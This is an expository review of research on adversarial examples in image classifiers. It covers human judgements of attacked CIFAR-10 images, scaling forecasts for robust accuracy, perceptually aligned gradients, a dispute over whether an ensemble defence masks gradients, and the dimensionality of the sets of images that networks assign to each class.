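In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a machine had labelled an image. They ran eight experiments on five sets of adversarial images, including nonsense patterns that networks classify as familiar objects. People could pick the machine's label from a list, even for some patterns that earlier researchers had called unrecognisable.

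In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues disputed this result. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. For example, people can choose "school bus" over "teapot" for a pattern of yellow and black stripes without seeing a bus in it. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

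Even strong agreement would not have shown that these images fool people. A person can predict a network's mistake without making it, and many of the images did not begin as photographs with a correct label.

### Changes that alter what people see

The strongest evidence that small changes can alter people's labels comes from attacks on robust networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found that small changes designed on robust networks could strongly shift the category people reported, while changes designed on ordinary networks could not. The paper calls these changes "wormholes" because they connect images that are close in pixel distance but look like different things. It leaves open whether every photograph has a wormhole nearby, and whether robust networks can find all of them.

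Bartoldson and colleagues found similar images at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images, and the three people then labelled the originals. The table compares their results with the network's. The last column assumes that people and GPT-4 would also have been right about the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right.

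| Who labelled the images | Originals of the 2,629 | Attacked versions of the 2,629 | All 10,000 attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 76% | 0% | 73.71% |
| Three people, on average | 85–89% | 64% | 90.46% |
| GPT-4 | Not tested | 44% | 85.31% |

The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from the participants' average accuracy of 90.46%. But they also mislabelled roughly one in eight of the originals, since CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and some are hard to recognise. The attack therefore accounts for only about 600 (6% of the test set) of their roughly 950 errors on the attacked versions. Even this may be slightly too high, because they had already seen the attacked versions when they labelled the originals.

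Bartoldson and colleagues considered an image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. Some of these had become ambiguous, and on 39% of them most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

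The study tests people only on images designed to fool a network. Bartoldson and colleagues note that an attack designed for people might fool them more often, so the 90.46% figure does not measure human robust accuracy.

Whether these cases count as human errors depends on how the true label is defined. If a photograph of a horse keeps the label "horse" after it is altered, people who now see something else are wrong, and human vision is not fully robust at 8/255. If the true label is whatever people see after careful inspection, they are right and the budget is too large. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by testing hurried people, whose answers they could compare with unhurried ones. They note that experiments on unhurried people would need a better standard of truth than human labels. Under either definition, human vision does not show that a classifier could correctly keep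 the original label on every image in these balls.

### A forecast that levels off near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images. For perfectly realistic artificial images, one of the formulas they fitted to the results is

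L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the network's loss, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. They calculate that a loss of E corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used to train their best network.

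The forecast and the human score are close, and Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that invalid images explain both. But the match could be partly a coincidence. E is the limit for one family of networks and one approach to training, given better images than any generator had produced, and another design could have a lower limit. The human score also includes mistakes people make without any attack. If the 727 invalid images were the only ones that couldn't be classified correctly, the ceiling on accuracy would be nearly 93%.

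### Perceptually aligned gradients

Attacks on robust networks affect people more than attacks on ordinary networks do, which suggests that robust networks rely on features closer to those people use. Their gradients are further evidence. The gradient for a class lists how much a small change to each pixel value in an image would raise the network's score for that class. An attacker who starts with a picture of a dog and repeatedly follows an ordinary network's gradient for "cat" usually gets a grainy picture of a dog. With an adversarially trained network and a large budget, the picture begins to look like a cat. Researchers call such gradients *perceptually aligned*.

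In 2019, Simran Kaur, Jeremy Cohen and Zachary Lipton tested whether this effect is specific to adversarial training. They also found it in classifiers that use *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and chooses the label the copies receive most often. They suggested that perceptually aligned gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers.

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, shows why this could happen. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. If a classifier averages the weak features, following its gradient changes all of them slightly, which would look like noise in a picture. A robust classifier uses only the strong feature, so its score rises only if that feature changes. If people use the same strong feature, the change will look meaningful to them.

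But people don't use some robust features, such as the number of bright pixels in an MNIST digit. Robust networks also make many mistakes that people do not. About 280 (11%) of the 2,629 images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network led most of the people tested to the same wrong answer.

Comparisons across many networks give limited support for a link between robustness and human-like vision. Hoak, Li and McDaniel ran AutoAttack on 144 models and scored them on 105 benchmarks, some of which measured agreement with human behaviour and brain activity. On average, agreement with people was only weakly correlated with robustness. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, which studied other kinds of image changes, reports that attacks succeeded less often on larger models but differences between human and machine vision persisted.

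### The dispute over an ensemble defence

In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence inspired partly by human vision. The defence gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. They reported high robust accuracy without adversarial training. They also found that attacks on the system produced changes that looked like the target class, as expected when gradients are perceptually aligned.

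Later that year, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust. They attributed the failure of standard attacks to *gradient masking*, in which adversarial examples still exist nearby but the gradient no longer leads an attacker to them. The defence's random noise and its way of combining predictions caused this masking. They reported that an attack adapted to the design removed most of the defence's robust accuracy.

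Fort replied in a January 2025 note that an error in the attack's code had allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the intended budget of 8/255. Fort reports that the defence keeps some robustness when the attack stays within this budget, and that the attacks that still succeed often produce changes that make sense to people.

If the note is right about the code, the attacks that exceeded the budget are not evidence against the defence at 8/255, since a change of 160 levels can turn almost any picture into another. But the claim that the defence keeps some robustness is weaker than the original claim, and the coding error does not show that the gradients are unmasked. Researchers could settle the matter by correcting the attack, running it again and checking the size of every change. Recognisable images from one attack are not enough, because another attack might find a smaller change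 that makes no sense to people.

### How widely a network's classes spread

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest that networks are vulnerable because they confidently assign far too wide a range of images to each class. For a class c, they study the set of all images x for which

p(c | x) > 0.9

where p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to that class. They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold*. To sample it, they start with random static and change the pixels to raise the class's probability until it passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times.

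They then measure in how many directions the sampled images vary. Their main measure is the *participation ratio*:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary by 4, 1 and 1 along three directions, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

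The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances are almost equal when the dimension is high, so a ratio close to 1 indicates a high dimension. Measuring a high-dimensional set accurately this way would take an impractical number of samples, so the results for networks are only lower bounds.

Salvatore and colleagues applied both measures to 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives participation ratios for four of them.

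| Network | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | About 3,060 of a possible 3,072 | Noise |
| A robust network from 2020 | 43.21% | From 1,397 (dogs) to 3,016 (frogs) | Noise |
| A more robust network from 2020 | 60.04% | 307 (dogs) and 289 (horses) | Some recognisable dogs and horses |
| A robust network from 2023 | 71.07% | 140 (horses), 133 (dogs) and 80 (deer) | Some recognisable horses, dogs and deer |

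Photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class have a participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, of about 10. The difference between photographs and the images a network assigns to a class is even larger on ImageNet, where the ratio is about 20 for photographs and more than 130,000 for an ordinary network. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results. The set of images it matched to a meaningless string of letters was about as high-dimensional as the sets it matched to real descriptions.

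The proposed explanation is geometric. If a class spreads in almost every direction, any image is likely to be close to it. In a simplified model, a class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, and the expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, the first term falls from 509 when d is 20 to 2 when d is 3,060. As this model predicts, the CIFAR-10 networks with lower participation ratios tended to have higher robust accuracy, and random static was farther from their classes.

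However, the model does not explain why such small changes are enough. Salvatore and colleagues calculate a squared distance of about 50, or an ℓ2 distance of about 7, for an ellipsoid that fills all 3,072 dimensions, but an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.7.

The image sampling method also makes the correlation harder to interpret, because a high participation ratio may be a result of vulnerability rather than its cause. If a network is easy to fool, a small change to random static is enough to pass the 0.9 threshold. The resulting samples are still nearly random static, which varies in every direction, so their participation ratio has to be high.

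The threshold is also stricter for some networks than for others. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of at least 95%, while robust networks usually give 60% to 70%. A 90% threshold therefore selects typical images for an ordinary network but unusually clear ones for a robust network, which alone could make the robust network's set look smaller.

The comparison with people has a similar problem, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe collections of photographs, not everything people would confidently label. People still recognise a cat under faint random noise, which can vary in all 3,072 directions. Adding such noisy images to the collections would barely change the participation ratio, which gives little weight to small variations, but it could greatly raise a dimension estimated from nearest neighbours. Strictly, each network's set also has all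 3,072 dimensions, since a small enough change to any pixel leaves the probability above 0.9.

The samples still show a clear difference from human vision. Even a network with 43% robust accuracy confidently assigns static to classes such as "dog", which people would not do. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce this spread, so the results don't show whether reducing it would make networks more robust. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical networks with and without a penalty on the spread, then comparing their robust accuracy.
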